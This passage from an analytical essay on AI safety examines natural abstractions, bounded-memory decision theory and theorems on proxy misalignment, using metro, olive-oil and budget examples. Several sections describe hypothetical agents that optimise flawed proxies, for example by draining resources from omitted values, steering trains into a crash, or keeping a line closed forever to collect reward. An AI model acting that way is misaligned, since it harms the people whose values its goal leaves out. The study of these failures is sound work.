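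The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If Carol knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads, she can still learn from the exact count whether to expect 600 or 900 heads in the second. So a variable can be easy to determine from many parts of a system and still leave out much of the information those parts share.

An error of 0.12 bits is small enough for Carol's purposes, but entropy depends only on probabilities, not on how much harm an event does. The water contaminant that appears one day in ten thousand has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, roughly one-eightieth of that error. A model with no information about the contaminant would easily stay within such a bound. The guarantees about nearly optimal policies and recovered world models have the same weakness.

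The bound on the error also grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a biased die and find that the bound is quite poor when each roll is a separate part. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two large parts, since either half gives a good estimate of the bias. Grouping makes it easier to detect what all the rolls have in common, but it does not help to identify anything peculiar to one roll.

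### One bad barrel in a hundred

Suppose a factory mixes a batch of olive oil and fills 100 barrels with it. Acidity varies from batch to batch. A sample from one barrel typically differs from the batch's average acidity by 0.07 points, so the mean of samples from 50 barrels typically differs from it by about 0.01. The manager can learn the average from either half of the barrels. Once she knows it, measuring one barrel barely helps her predict another's acidity. This makes the batch's average acidity approximately a natural latent.

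Suppose a worker fills barrel 37 without noticing that it once held a solvent. The oil in it contains 5 milligrams of solvent per kilogram, and the safe limit is 1. The average across the batch is 0.05, a twentieth of the limit. No test on the other 99 barrels can reveal the problem, so the contamination fails the redundancy condition and is not part of the natural latent. But whoever buys barrel 37 cares much more about the solvent than about the acidity. Natural latents capture common causes well but leave out isolated accidents like this one. If the worker had instead spilled the solvent into the mixing tank, every barrel would contain it, and the contamination would be part of the natural latent.

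A manager who tracks only what the barrels share can still know the risk. She may know from experience that one barrel in a thousand is contaminated, so a batch of 100 has about a 9.5 percent chance of containing at least one, but she can't tell which barrels are contaminated.

The theorems identify variables that different minds can be expected to share, but an agent can track local variables too. If it already knows that solvent is the thing to record, one yes-or-no variable for each barrel takes only 100 bits. But each barrel also has a lid, a lining, a position in the warehouse and a history of previous loads, and an agent much smaller than the world has to leave out most such details.

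Optimists can also appeal to the hypothesis itself, since a detail that causes a catastrophe must have large effects somewhere, and Wentworth's theory counts such details as worth tracking. If barrel 37 goes to a school kitchen and 200 children fall ill, the contamination will leave traces in hospital records, leftover food and newspapers. Someone could learn of it from any of these, so it would have become information at a distance. But most of these traces appear after the harm. While the barrel is in the warehouse, the only signs of the problem are in the barrel itself and perhaps in the worker's memory.

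To act in time, an agent has to predict that a detail would spread if it were present. It can often do this because the same kinds of accident recur. Thousands of poisonings have given people the concept of a toxin, which is redundant across those cases and is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. An agent with that concept knows to test every barrel before any of its own customers falls ill. So the hypothesis supports the optimist when a new danger belongs to a familiar kind. It offers much less support when the danger is the first of its kind, because there are no earlier cases from which the agent could have learned the concept.

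### Sensitive dependence on small causes

Chaos is a common objection to coarse models. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part and repeat. Two starting numbers that differ by a billionth will be about half a unit apart after 29 steps. Predicting each further step requires knowing the starting number twice as precisely.

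In the theory of natural abstractions, chaos supports the optimist's case. Wentworth and Lorell use chaos to explain why distant chunks of gas are independent once an agent knows the temperature. Chan and colleagues, in their account of Wentworth's views, describe three mechanisms that work together. Physical interactions are local, so information has to pass through many intermediate layers to reach distant places. Noise removes some of it at each layer, and chaos makes the loss faster. Together, these mechanisms are supposed to explain why so little information about any system ends up in many places at once.

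But a detail can still affect the future after it stops being useful for predicting it. A slight movement of air today may help determine whether a storm forms next month, even though no feasible measurement of that movement would improve the forecast. Every low-dimensional summary may therefore omit a detail that decides whether a storm hits a town. This means an agent can't literally track everything that matters if its goal depends on the weather a month ahead.

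This weakens the optimist's case less than it may seem to. If no agent could measure the air's exact movements precisely enough, a finer abstraction would not have helped. The agent can still learn how often storms occur and build a sea wall. Critics have a much stronger argument about details that an agent could have measured, such as a crack in a wheel or a spark in a fuel store. A small cause has a large effect there too, but only a few places are so sensitive, and an inspector who knew where to look could find them.

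Chaos adds to the critics' worry about powerful actions. An agent that cannot predict individual storms has to rely on their frequency, which depends on slower variables such as sea temperature. If the agent changes those variables, for instance by dimming sunlight on a large scale, past frequencies may become a poor guide. It then needs a model of what determines the frequency, and that model could be missing something that has not yet caused a bad prediction.

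### Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique

For the optimist, the most important criticism concerns low dimensionality. Wentworth had written that abstractability was "basically proven". Chan and colleagues replied that the theorems don't address the size of the summaries. They strongly agree that good low-dimensional summaries exist at large distances in our universe, but think the evidence for this comes from examples and intuition. Wentworth conceded the point, saying that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied low dimensionality in practice, which is arguably not true in general. For example, when a file is copied without error through a thousand computers, every bit satisfies a deterministic constraint, so a ten-gigabyte file has a summary of 80 billion dimensions at the far end of the chain. The Telephone theorem establishes that any information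 that survives must survive almost exactly, but it does not limit how much survives.

Chan and colleagues also object that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. If two particles always lie on the same side of a line, you can tell from either one's position which side the other is on, so the positions contain redundant information. Physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy then disappears. Similarly, if the manager records the batch average and each barrel's difference from it as the variables, she can no longer recover the average from the differences.

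Wentworth answered that physics strongly favours some divisions because interactions are local. An agent's senses deliver information about one patch of space at a time, not a blend of distant patches. One of the critics remained tentatively sceptical, since a centre of mass blends the positions of many particles and is still a reasonable quantity to use. Wentworth's answer seems convincing for barrels in a warehouse, but it is less clear what the natural parts of an economy or a legal system would be.

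Another difficulty is that the Telephone theorem describes what survives in an infinite limit, but most useful concepts apply over moderate distances. Chan and colleagues point out that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise long before reaching another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover finite cases, and later said they were harder than he had expected. The paper on natural latents makes some progress, because its bounds apply to two parts at any distance and include an explicit error. The bounds do not determine which distances an agent should care about, because that depends on its goal.

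The theorems also don't account for how much computation an inference takes. A one-way function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Its output fully determines its input, so in information-theoretic terms someone who has the output also has the input, even though she can't work it out. Similarly, an agent could have sensor readings that determine whether barrel 37 is contaminated but be unable to extract the answer before the barrel leaves. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said his main work at the time was on how abstractions are represented. The 2025 result still guarantees translation only in principle, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to do the hard work of matching words to variables.

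Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but Chan and colleagues noted that almost two years after he announced a project to test it, no major experiments had appeared. He replied that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks and was trying to find the right theory before producing results that would convince others. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that work on the hypothesis occupies the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Most of the direct evidence on convergence comes from other researchers, who measure how similar the internal representations of different neural networks are.

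### Whether the observer decides

Some critics think that abstractions depend too much on the observer for different minds to converge on the same ones. Traditional navigators in the Pacific, for example, keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists found the method hard to understand, and some took the island for an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. The two groups' concepts differed enough to cause serious confusion, even though both had human brains and sailed similar seas.

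According to *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), the hypothesis predicts shared concepts only among minds that encounter similar data and face similar pressures and constraints. A man who has never come across a laptop and has no concept of one is therefore not evidence against it, but he would be if he became a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still lacked the concept. These conditions make the hypothesis more plausible but less useful to the optimist, because an agent in a new situation may not yet have the data to form the concept it needs.

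Wentworth accepts that goals also matter, since an alien with no interest in anything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. He maintains that goals only affect which concepts a mind picks from a fixed, discrete set, so a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but it won't have a slightly different one. Chan and colleagues observe that no theorem yet shows this. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant across its parts, but so is any mixture of the two, so redundancy alone does not explain why minds should track speed and temperature separately. Even if the set is fixed, an agent can miss a variable because nothing in its goal or experience has yet led it to pick that concept.

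Strong convergence would not clearly favour the optimist either. If a superhuman agent learns the same summaries as human experts, it may well omit the same variables they do, including any that later prove decisive. Chan and colleagues mention that larger minds may be able to track things in more detail, which would help with details that people lack the capacity to track. If the agent instead learns quite different summaries, it might notice what every expert has missed, but people would find it much harder to check whether it had overlooked something they know.

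## What an agent with limited memory does best to ignore

An agent much smaller than the world can't keep track of everything it knows about, so it has to leave some things out. According to the best-developed theory of what it should leave out, an agent with ample memory for its problem should ignore nothing, but an agent short of memory does best, in some cases, to act as if certain possibilities didn't exist.

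### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage helped found the modern theory of choice under uncertainty. In his theory, a person lists every state the world might be in, works out what each available act would lead to in each state, and makes one decision that provides for every contingency. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage summed this up with the proverb "Look before you leap", but he didn't think anyone could always live by it. He wrote that people cope by "artificially confining attention to so small a world" that they can look before they leap there. For example, a metro passenger asks whether the blue line is running today, but not what she would do if the city abolished the metro.

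Savage admitted that he could not give criteria for choosing a small world. He thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience that could not be reduced to complete and precise principles, although he noted that people have a lot of practice at it and largely agree. His theory therefore explains how to make a decision once the relevant variables have been selected, but not how to select them.

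Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage was so cautious. Savage's axioms require a person's decisions to be consistent with one another, but they don't ensure that her beliefs are accurate. She has to reach good beliefs informally, by imagining each piece of news she might receive, asking what she would then believe, and revising her opinions until they fit together. She can finish this only in a small world. In a large one, she will think hard about likely events and much less about barely possible ones. Binmore adds that she would be foolish not to think again when one of the neglected events occurs, which is good advice if the event leaves her time to think.

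### A guess every day, with too little memory

Leung borrows Savage's terms but defines them by a ratio. In his model, one of N possible states of the world is true and remains true. In each period, the agent guesses which one it is and then receives a noisy signal. It gains from a correct guess but never finds out whether it was right. An agent with unlimited memory could combine all the signals and would eventually become certain. Leung's agent has to store everything it has learned in one of M memory states. Each signal can move it to a different memory state, which determines its next guess. Before the first period, the agent picks the rules for moving between memory states that will give it the highest average payoff in the long run. The world is small if N/M is small, and big otherwise.

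The agent's loss is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of that of an agent with unlimited memory. Leung proves that with the best rules the loss is less than

K r^⌊(M − 1)/N⌋,

where K and r depend on the problem, r is less than 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof uses a dial shaped like a star, with one arm for each possible state. With three states and 31 positions, there is a centre and three arms of ten positions each. The agent moves outwards along an arm when a signal supports that state, and is slower to move back when a signal supports another. Adding one more position to every arm takes N extra positions and multiplies the bound by r, so the bound falls exponentially as M/N grows.

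This result supports the optimists in two ways. First, the bound doesn't depend on how many different signals there are, because the agent stores a verdict on the evidence rather than the evidence itself. If it stored the latest signals exactly, a million positions would hold the last six signals when there are ten possible signals, but only the last two when there are a thousand. Large amounts of detailed data are therefore no obstacle in themselves, as long as few states matter. Second, Leung shows that a single set of rules approaches perfect guessing as memory grows, whatever the prior probabilities and payoffs, so an agent with enough memory doesn't have to know beforehand which states are likely or important.

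An agent with little memory can do best by never guessing a particular state, however much evidence for it arrives. Leung proves that for any number of states above two and any amount of memory, there is some problem in which the best policy ignores a state. He also proves that for any given problem, an agent with enough memory should ignore none. Optimists can therefore argue that an agent whose memory keeps growing will eventually have enough for any given problem, though critics can reply that the world may contain a problem too big for any particular agent.

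### Three possible causes and three memory states

Suppose a recurring fault on a metro line has one of three equally likely causes: the track, the signalling or the power supply. Each day an agent receives a report that names one of them. The report is I times as likely to name the true cause as either of the others, so when I is 2, it is right half the time. The agent has three memory states. It scores 1 for guessing the cause correctly and 0 for guessing wrong.

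Leung compares two ways for the agent to use them. It can give one memory state to each cause and always believe the latest report. It is then right with probability

I/(I + 2).

Or it can ignore the power supply and use all three memory states to tell the other two causes apart. One state stands for confidence that the track is to blame, one for confidence that the signalling is, and one for doubt. The agent disregards reports that blame the power supply. It rarely leaves a confident state, and needs two reports in a row against its view (not counting those it disregards) to cross to the opposite one. If the track is really to blame, the agent therefore spends about I² times as long confident of the right answer as of the wrong one. It is always wrong when the power supply is to blame, which happens a third of the time, so its overall chance of being right approaches

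(2/3) × I²/(1 + I²).

| Signal strength I | Considers all three causes | Ignores one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.641 |

An agent does better to ignore one of the three causes when I is between 1 and 3. In that range the reports are so unreliable that an agent considering all three keeps changing its mind, and it gains more by being steady about two causes than it loses by ignoring the third. When the reports are better, the loss from ignoring a third of the possibilities outweighs the gain.

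Neither of these two mechanisms is known to be the best possible, and Leung describes finding the best one as generally intractable. But he proves a broader result for problems in which all states are alike and the agent has as many memory states as there are possible states, with an even number of each. Among rules that treat all the states they consider the same way, the best ones ignore at least one state whenever the signals are weaker than a threshold, which rises with the number of states. With four states, the threshold is an I of about 2.7. With 100 states, it is about 99, which means each signal is right about half the time.

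### When a wrong guess is expensive

Critics of abstraction worry about serious mistakes, but in the example all mistakes are equally bad. The following variation, which is not in Leung's paper, compares a few mechanisms and is not a theorem.

Suppose that I is still 2, and that the agent loses an extra C for each wrong guess when the power supply is to blame. An agent that ignores the power supply always guesses wrong in that case, so its average payoff is 0.533 − C/3. An agent that considers all three causes guesses wrong half the time in that case, so its average payoff is 0.5 − C/6. Ignoring the power supply is better only if C is below 0.2. The saving in memory therefore justifies ignoring a cause only when that cause is at most slightly more serious than the others.

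The agent can do better still by ignoring the track instead. It then usually notices when the power supply is to blame, and its average payoff is about 0.533 − C/15, which is higher than if it considered everything, for any positive C. Once C is above 3, even an agent that blames the power supply every day without reading the reports does better than one that ignores the track. So when C is high, the agent attends to the dangerous cause, but it may neglect another cause to do so.

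This suggests that an agent will stop ignoring a possibility once ignoring it harms the agent itself. A general result from Leung also suggests this. The states an agent does best to ignore include those that are very unlikely and those in which a correct guess is worth little. When wrong guesses have zero payoff, a state's weight in the agent's average payoff is its probability times the value of guessing it correctly. A state a thousand times rarer than another therefore carries the same weight if guessing it correctly is worth a thousand times as much. As optimists would hope, rarity alone doesn't justify ignoring a catastrophe.

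But this assumes that the agent knows what it is ignoring. Whoever sets the rules for the dial has a complete list of states, with the probability and payoff of each, and only the memory that operates afterwards is limited. In the terms used for the metro, the result concerns unused variables, and an agent cannot give a high weight to groundwater if it was never on the list.

Two other features of the model make ignorance look more harmful than it often is. The agent gets no feedback from its mistakes, and Leung excludes actions that are acceptable in several states but not the best choice in any, such as building a bridge with a margin of safety.

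### Possibilities that look alike

Leung finds that an agent also has reason to ignore a state when the evidence for it looks too much like the evidence for another. Telling the two apart would use up a lot of memory and still leave the agent unsure. His example is an investor who reads a run of favourable forecasts. The market may be strong and the analysts independent, or the market may be only moderately strong and the analysts all repeating the same source. If the two situations produce similar forecasts, an investor with little memory may do best to ignore the second and treat the analysts as always independent.

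An engineer who assumes that a valve and a filter fail independently is in a similar position. Records of ordinary days look almost the same whether or not a flood could disable both. If the agent knows about the common cause and how much harm it would do, it should presumably keep that possibility and drop the assumption of independence. If it thinks the common cause is slightly less likely and no more harmful, it will drop the common cause instead. Its choice therefore depends on its estimate of the harm, which may be the least reliable part of its model.

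Greater ability can also lead an agent to ignore something that a less able agent considers. Leung constructs a case in which two agents have the same goal, prior beliefs and endless stream of evidence, but almost always disagree because one has more memory. As an illustration, suppose state 1 has a prior probability of 40 percent, states 2 and 3 have 30 percent each, and states 2 and 3 are the only pair that is easy to tell apart. An agent with one memory state can't learn anything, so it always guesses state 1 and is right 40 percent of the time. An agent with two memory states can use them to separate states 2 and 3. If the signals distinguish those states almost perfectly, the agent is right nearly 60 percent of the time, but it never considers state 1, which has the highest prior probability.

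The better agent is better by the standard of their shared goal, but it has not noticed everything the weaker one noticed. People who supervise a superhuman agent therefore can't treat its overall success as proof that it has accounted for a particular danger they know about. In small worlds the problem disappears because agents with plenty of memory all come close to the right answer.

### Whether capacity can outgrow complexity

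An obvious reply is that memory is cheap, so the agent can have more of it. Leung examines what happens when the number of states, N, and the amount of memory, M, both grow without limit, with N proportional to M^h. When memory grows a hundredfold, the number of states grows tenfold if h is 1/2 and a hundredfold if h is 1.

When h is below 1, memory grows faster than complexity and the loss falls to zero. When h is 1 or more, the agent ends up ignoring nearly all of the states, meaning that it almost never guesses them, whatever rules it uses. If no small group of states holds a substantial share of the prior probability, its chance of guessing correctly falls towards zero. A large memory doesn't prevent this, because the memory available for each state isn't growing. Even constant memory per state is not enough, because the agent needs more evidence to tell each state from the others as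 their number grows.

There is an important exception when half of the prior probability stays on a single state, because the agent can always guess that state and be right half the time. Similarly, an agent whose stakes are concentrated in a few states can watch those and lose little by ignoring the rest. If the optimists are right that few variables matter to any one goal, the agent is in this position.

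The result also assumes that no signal comes close to ruling out a state. A reliable laboratory test for a contaminant does come close, so an agent that can order such tests is better off than the theorem implies.

Storage alone will seldom force a modern machine to ignore a variable it already knows to be important. The theorem's M counts memory states, not units of storage, and a machine with b bits has 2^b memory states. Each extra bit therefore doubles M, while each extra yes-or-no variable at most doubles N. Thirty such variables produce about a billion combinations, while a single kilobyte of storage has about 2^8,000 memory states. Leung notes that an agent able to track its belief with a real number would in effect be an ideal Bayesian.

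Computation and attention are more plausible bottlenecks than memory. Leung's model doesn't count the effort of working out how to turn the dial or of choosing the rules. An agent can easily store the condition of every pump, valve and cable in a city, but it can't examine what every combination of faults would do. Binmore argues that more computing power does not remove the difficulty, because large worlds by their nature exceed any agent's capacity. He remarks that nobody would say Isaac Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. A brilliant thinker can reasonably omit something true, as Newton did, but his omission was harmless for centuries because no one was building anything that moved that fast.

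### Refining the model on demand

An agent that can't consider everything at once might still do so over time, by working with a coarse model, trying out alternatives, and switching when it finds a better one. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) analyses a search of this kind. The agent forecasts a series of events and learns after each forecast whether the event happened. It holds only two models at a time, the one it is using and one alternative. After each outcome, it keeps whichever model is more probable given all the data so far, and then draws a new alternative.

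Laskey proves that the agent's forecasts will eventually match those of the correct model. The proof assumes that the list of possible models is finite and includes the correct one, and that the agent returns to every model infinitely often. The agent can go for long stretches without trying the correct model and still succeed, as long as it never stops returning to it.

This is encouraging for the optimist, since the agent never needs to hold the whole list in mind. But the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes to improve, and as Laskey writes, "real forecasters cannot wait until infinity." How quickly the agent improves depends on how well it picks alternatives to its present model. To pick well, it needs some sign of what is wrong with that model, and a variable that has caused no bad forecasts provides none.

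A finite agent may also be unable to tell when its situation has changed. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) points out that every agent anyone builds must compress its history into a finite set of internal states, and it measures how much an agent's performance can differ between visits to the same state. If a dry tunnel and a tunnel about to flood leave the metro agent in the same internal state, it can't tell when to look more closely.

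The search also requires a very complete archive. To judge a new model, the agent has to test it on all past data, including variables that none of its earlier models used. If the metro agent first suspects groundwater in its tenth year, it can test the idea straight away only if someone has been recording the level of the river. Laskey doubts that a single agent could keep so much, and describes a version that forgets old data and compares its two models only on a recent trial period. This agent never settles on one model for good, because a wrong model that happens to do well in one period can always replace the correct one. Longer trials make this rarer, but they also keep the agent using a bad model for longer.

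Forgetting is particularly dangerous when harm is rare. Suppose the contaminant appears in a city's water one day in ten thousand. One model gives it that probability, another gives it one in a billion, and the agent starts with no preference between them. About 99 percent of 100-day trials contain no contaminated day, and after each of these the agent very slightly prefers the one-in-a-billion model. An agent with the full record would normally switch to the correct model after one contaminated day and keep it.

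If the correct model isn't on the list, the first version of the search settles on the model whose forecasts score best on average, whatever that model leaves out.

### Looking things up and the frame problem

Optimists can answer that the archive doesn't have to be inside the agent. Laskey describes an agent that consults one adviser at a time. Each adviser has a model and keeps track of how well that model has predicted events. The agent regularly interviews another adviser and switches if that one seems more likely to be right. Its forecasts eventually become correct if one of the advisers has a correct model and the agent interviews every adviser infinitely often. A superhuman agent with access to libraries, databases and human experts could do much the same. For example, it could learn about groundwater from a hydrologist even if it had never modelled a river.

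The agent still has to decide whom to ask and what about. Suppose it is planning to run longer trains. It could check the strength of the platforms, the load on the power supply, the width of the emergency exits or the nesting habits of local birds. It can't check every fact for relevance, because the checking would never end. To choose sensibly, it needs some idea of which facts might affect the outcome, but that idea is unreliable if its model is missing a variable. Philosophers call this the frame problem, after a narrower puzzle in early AI research about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Savage faced a version of the same problem when he couldn't give rules for choosing a small world.

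People solve the frame problem passably every day, and Savage observed that they tend to agree about what to leave out. An agent can search more widely before an irreversible action than before a routine one. It can also ask open questions, such as what has gone wrong on other metros that introduced longer trains, and the answers may include variables it hadn't thought of. I think this is the optimists' best reply to the problem of limited memory. It works when someone has recorded the danger and the agent's question leads to the record.

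Without a record to consult, the agent has to rely on a general sense of when to be suspicious. Binmore says there is currently no formal model of how an agent should allocate limited computing power among events whose implications it has not yet explored. So no theorem shows whether a more capable agent will look in the right place.

### More power brings more of the world into play

An agent's abilities affect how much it needs to know as well as how much it can know. A program that only adjusts train times doesn't need a model of the river. If it can also dig tunnels, the river matters, and if it can redirect the city's electricity, so do the hospitals on the same grid. Each new ability adds states that call for different choices. In Leung's terms, N may rise along with M, and the outcome depends on which rises faster. The earlier argument that more powerful computers make the world itself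 more complex is another reason N may rise. Neither argument shows that complexity grows as fast as capacity, and nobody has measured the rates for a real agent.

In their formal work on the big world hypothesis, Lewandowski and colleagues prove the more limited claim that an agent can't produce some patterns of behaviour because it is a finite part of its world. These include any pattern that takes more steps to repeat than the agent has internal states. Giving the agent more capacity raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

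Lewandowski and colleagues' other theorems concern an objective called *interactivity*, which measures how much knowing an agent's past shortens the briefest description of its future behaviour. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple to describe anyway, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score high, an agent must keep behaving in ways that are complex but predictable from its experience. They prove that capacity limits how high any agent can score, and that an agent pursuing interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning.

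In another experiment, an agent observed only its own actions. Networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and did better when they were wider or deeper, while the more usual nonlinear networks collapsed. Extra capacity therefore helped only in networks that could keep learning.

Critics can use these results to show that a finite agent will always have more to learn about the world, but not that an agent with an ordinary goal will miss something important. An agent that only has to reach the end of a hallway can stop learning once it knows the way, without losing anything.

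Savage's small worlds also suggest a precaution. A metro passenger can safely leave most of the world out of her plans because her choice of train barely affects it. An agent that redesigns the water supply can't safely ignore as much, but it can remove some of the risk by declining powers it doesn't need and keeping its effects within the part of the world it understands. It would still need to predict roughly how far its effects reach, but that is easier than predicting every effect.

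## Variables that matter to people but not to the agent's goal

An agent can track every variable its own goal depends on and still do people great harm. The metro agent that gives no weight to residents' sleep may not need to track it. Suppose rubber pads under the rails would keep the noise of night trains from reaching residents. If every action leads to the same journey times with or without the pads, the agent can merge the two states under even the strictest criterion for abstraction.

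A more detailed model would not necessarily help the residents. Suppose the agent finds that people who sleep badly set off later, which spreads out the morning rush. It now has a reason to track their sleep, but also a reason to wake them at night.

### A goal that leaves out some attributes

How much harm this does depends partly on whether the agent can use resources needed for the other things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Her utility function U(s) measures how good a state s is. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if a function C(s), which rises with every attribute, is at most zero. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person can't change the world herself, so she gives a robot a proxy goal that depends on only J of the attributes,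 where J < L. The robot moves the world through feasible states towards the highest proxy utility it can reach. The robot's predictions are always correct, so any harm comes from its goal.

In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the system maximises only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which lowers utility to about 14. In a simulation that began with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Maximising any other pair of attributes also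 eventually led to a loss of utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If the world settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an included one, which would increase the proxy. This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lower bound may be tolerable.

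The second theorem assumes that for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or lowers true utility below u. Then for any u, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below it, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. If the compactness condition fails, this guarantee fails for some proxy.

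### Dividing a budget of 100

Suppose a city divides 100 million euros between faster trains and quieter tracks, with *a* million going to trains and *b* million to tracks. People's true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra million spent on either does less good than the one before. The agent's proxy is ln *a*.

| Trains (a) | Quiet (b) | Proxy: ln a | True utility: ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
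| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |

The agent raises its proxy from 3.91 to 4.61, and true utility falls from 7.82 to about 0. Moving from an even split to 99 and 1 produces nearly all of the proxy's gain and lowers true utility by 3.2. The last 0.01 of proxy gain lowers true utility by another 4.6, more than half of the total loss.

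The agent needs no concept of noise to do this. It only has to notice that there is money it hasn't yet spent on trains. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility is defined for all values of the attributes, and a logarithm is undefined at zero and below, so the example illustrates their theorem without quite meeting its conditions.)

### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth accepts that maximising a proxy is often harmful but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation. That explanation is too weak in one way, because the theorem predicts a disaster only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the law reserved 20 million euros for quieter tracks, the agent would stop at 80 and 20, and the loss would be small, with true utility at 7.38.

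Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that puts a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we map people's utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states they prefer. The robot behaves as before and people like the result no better, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. The robot then never reaches any of these states. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its lower bound, and every feasible state that puts it at its lower bound is worse for people than the current state. The robot then leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

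Actual Balance is plausible for many things people care about, but it can fail. Suppose the city starts with 20 for trains and 80 for quiet, and the law reserves 30 for quiet. The agent changes the split to 70 and 30, and true utility rises from 7.38 to 7.65 because the city had been neglecting its trains. So to argue that a goal which omits something important will make things worse, critics have to show that the omitted thing can fall a long way from its current level. Neth also points out that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives.

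Neth also objects that a proxy need not omit anything. It could include every attribute but weight them wrongly, for instance by counting two equally when one matters far more. Or it could measure something people don't care about that usually accompanies something they do care about.

### Goals that include everything people care about

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that depend on every attribute. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded, and that the proxy increases with all the same attributes as people's utility and can differ only in how it trades one attribute against another. They prove that some proxy of this kind will bring people's utility down to a given level η or below, however the agent optimises it, if and only if people's utility is η or below in some state on the Pareto frontier,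 the set of states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls.

In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible with the cheapest ingredients is on the Pareto frontier, even though it sacrifices satisfaction completely. So an agent could have a goal that always favours more satisfaction, other things being equal, and still run the restaurant this way.

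The same thing can happen with the city's budget. An agent that maximises 0.9999 ln a + 0.0001 ln b cares about quiet, but it still spends 99.99 on trains and 0.01 on quiet, which is as bad as before. An agent that gives trains only three times the weight of quiet spends 75 on trains and 25 on quiet, for a true utility of 7.54. The theorem proves that a ruinous set of weights exists, but moderate errors in the weights do little harm here.

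Cross and colleagues get a starker result for a world with a finite number of states, N. People rate each state from 0 to 1, and training ensures that the agent's ratings differ from theirs in at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if, as the agent's optimising power grows without limit, the outcome approaches the worst state by people's ratings. If people rate no state as perfect, and don't rate all states the same, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

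β ≥ 1/N.

A single wrong rating is therefore enough. If people give P states a perfect rating and use at least three different ratings overall, the threshold rises to (P + 1)/N, because the proxy then has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one.

The paper illustrates the threshold with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

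| Train 1 | Train 2 | People's rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| straight | turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| turns | straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| turns | turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states but causes the crash, knowing exactly where the switches are and what will happen. Twenty switches have about a million configurations, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9999 percent of them and still choose the worst.

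These results rest on strong assumptions, including that the agent has unlimited optimising power and so always finds the one state it overrates. A real agent might never find that state. The theorems also show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that the most natural of the proxies that pass a strict test would serve people well.

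An error can do harm even if it doesn't favour the worst possible setting of the switches. If a mistake gave the top rating to a random setting, a powerful agent would steer towards it. The danger therefore depends on how bad a typical setting is, and on a busy railway most are probably quite bad.

### Rewarding a means as an end

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that people value only for what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this with three states in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. On a metro line, these could be an ordinary day, worth 0 to people; a day when the line closes for engineering works, worth −1; and the day when the improvement opens, worth 20. Arranging the next works takes an average of 100 ordinary days. The best policy is to do the works promptly each time, which is worth about 0.19 a day to people.

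Now suppose the designers notice that people approve of engineering works and give the agent a reward of 1 for each day of works. The agent gets 1 a day if it keeps the line closed forever, but only about 0.21 a day if it finishes the works and waits for the next ones, so it never reopens the line. People get −1 every day, the worst possible result in this model, even though the goal omits nothing and its error of 2 points is small compared with the 20 points for an opening.

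Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this error. When people choose between short sequences of events, they consider what they expect to happen afterwards. An algorithm that ignores this will treat a promising situation as if it were good in itself.

### How much a designer would have to specify

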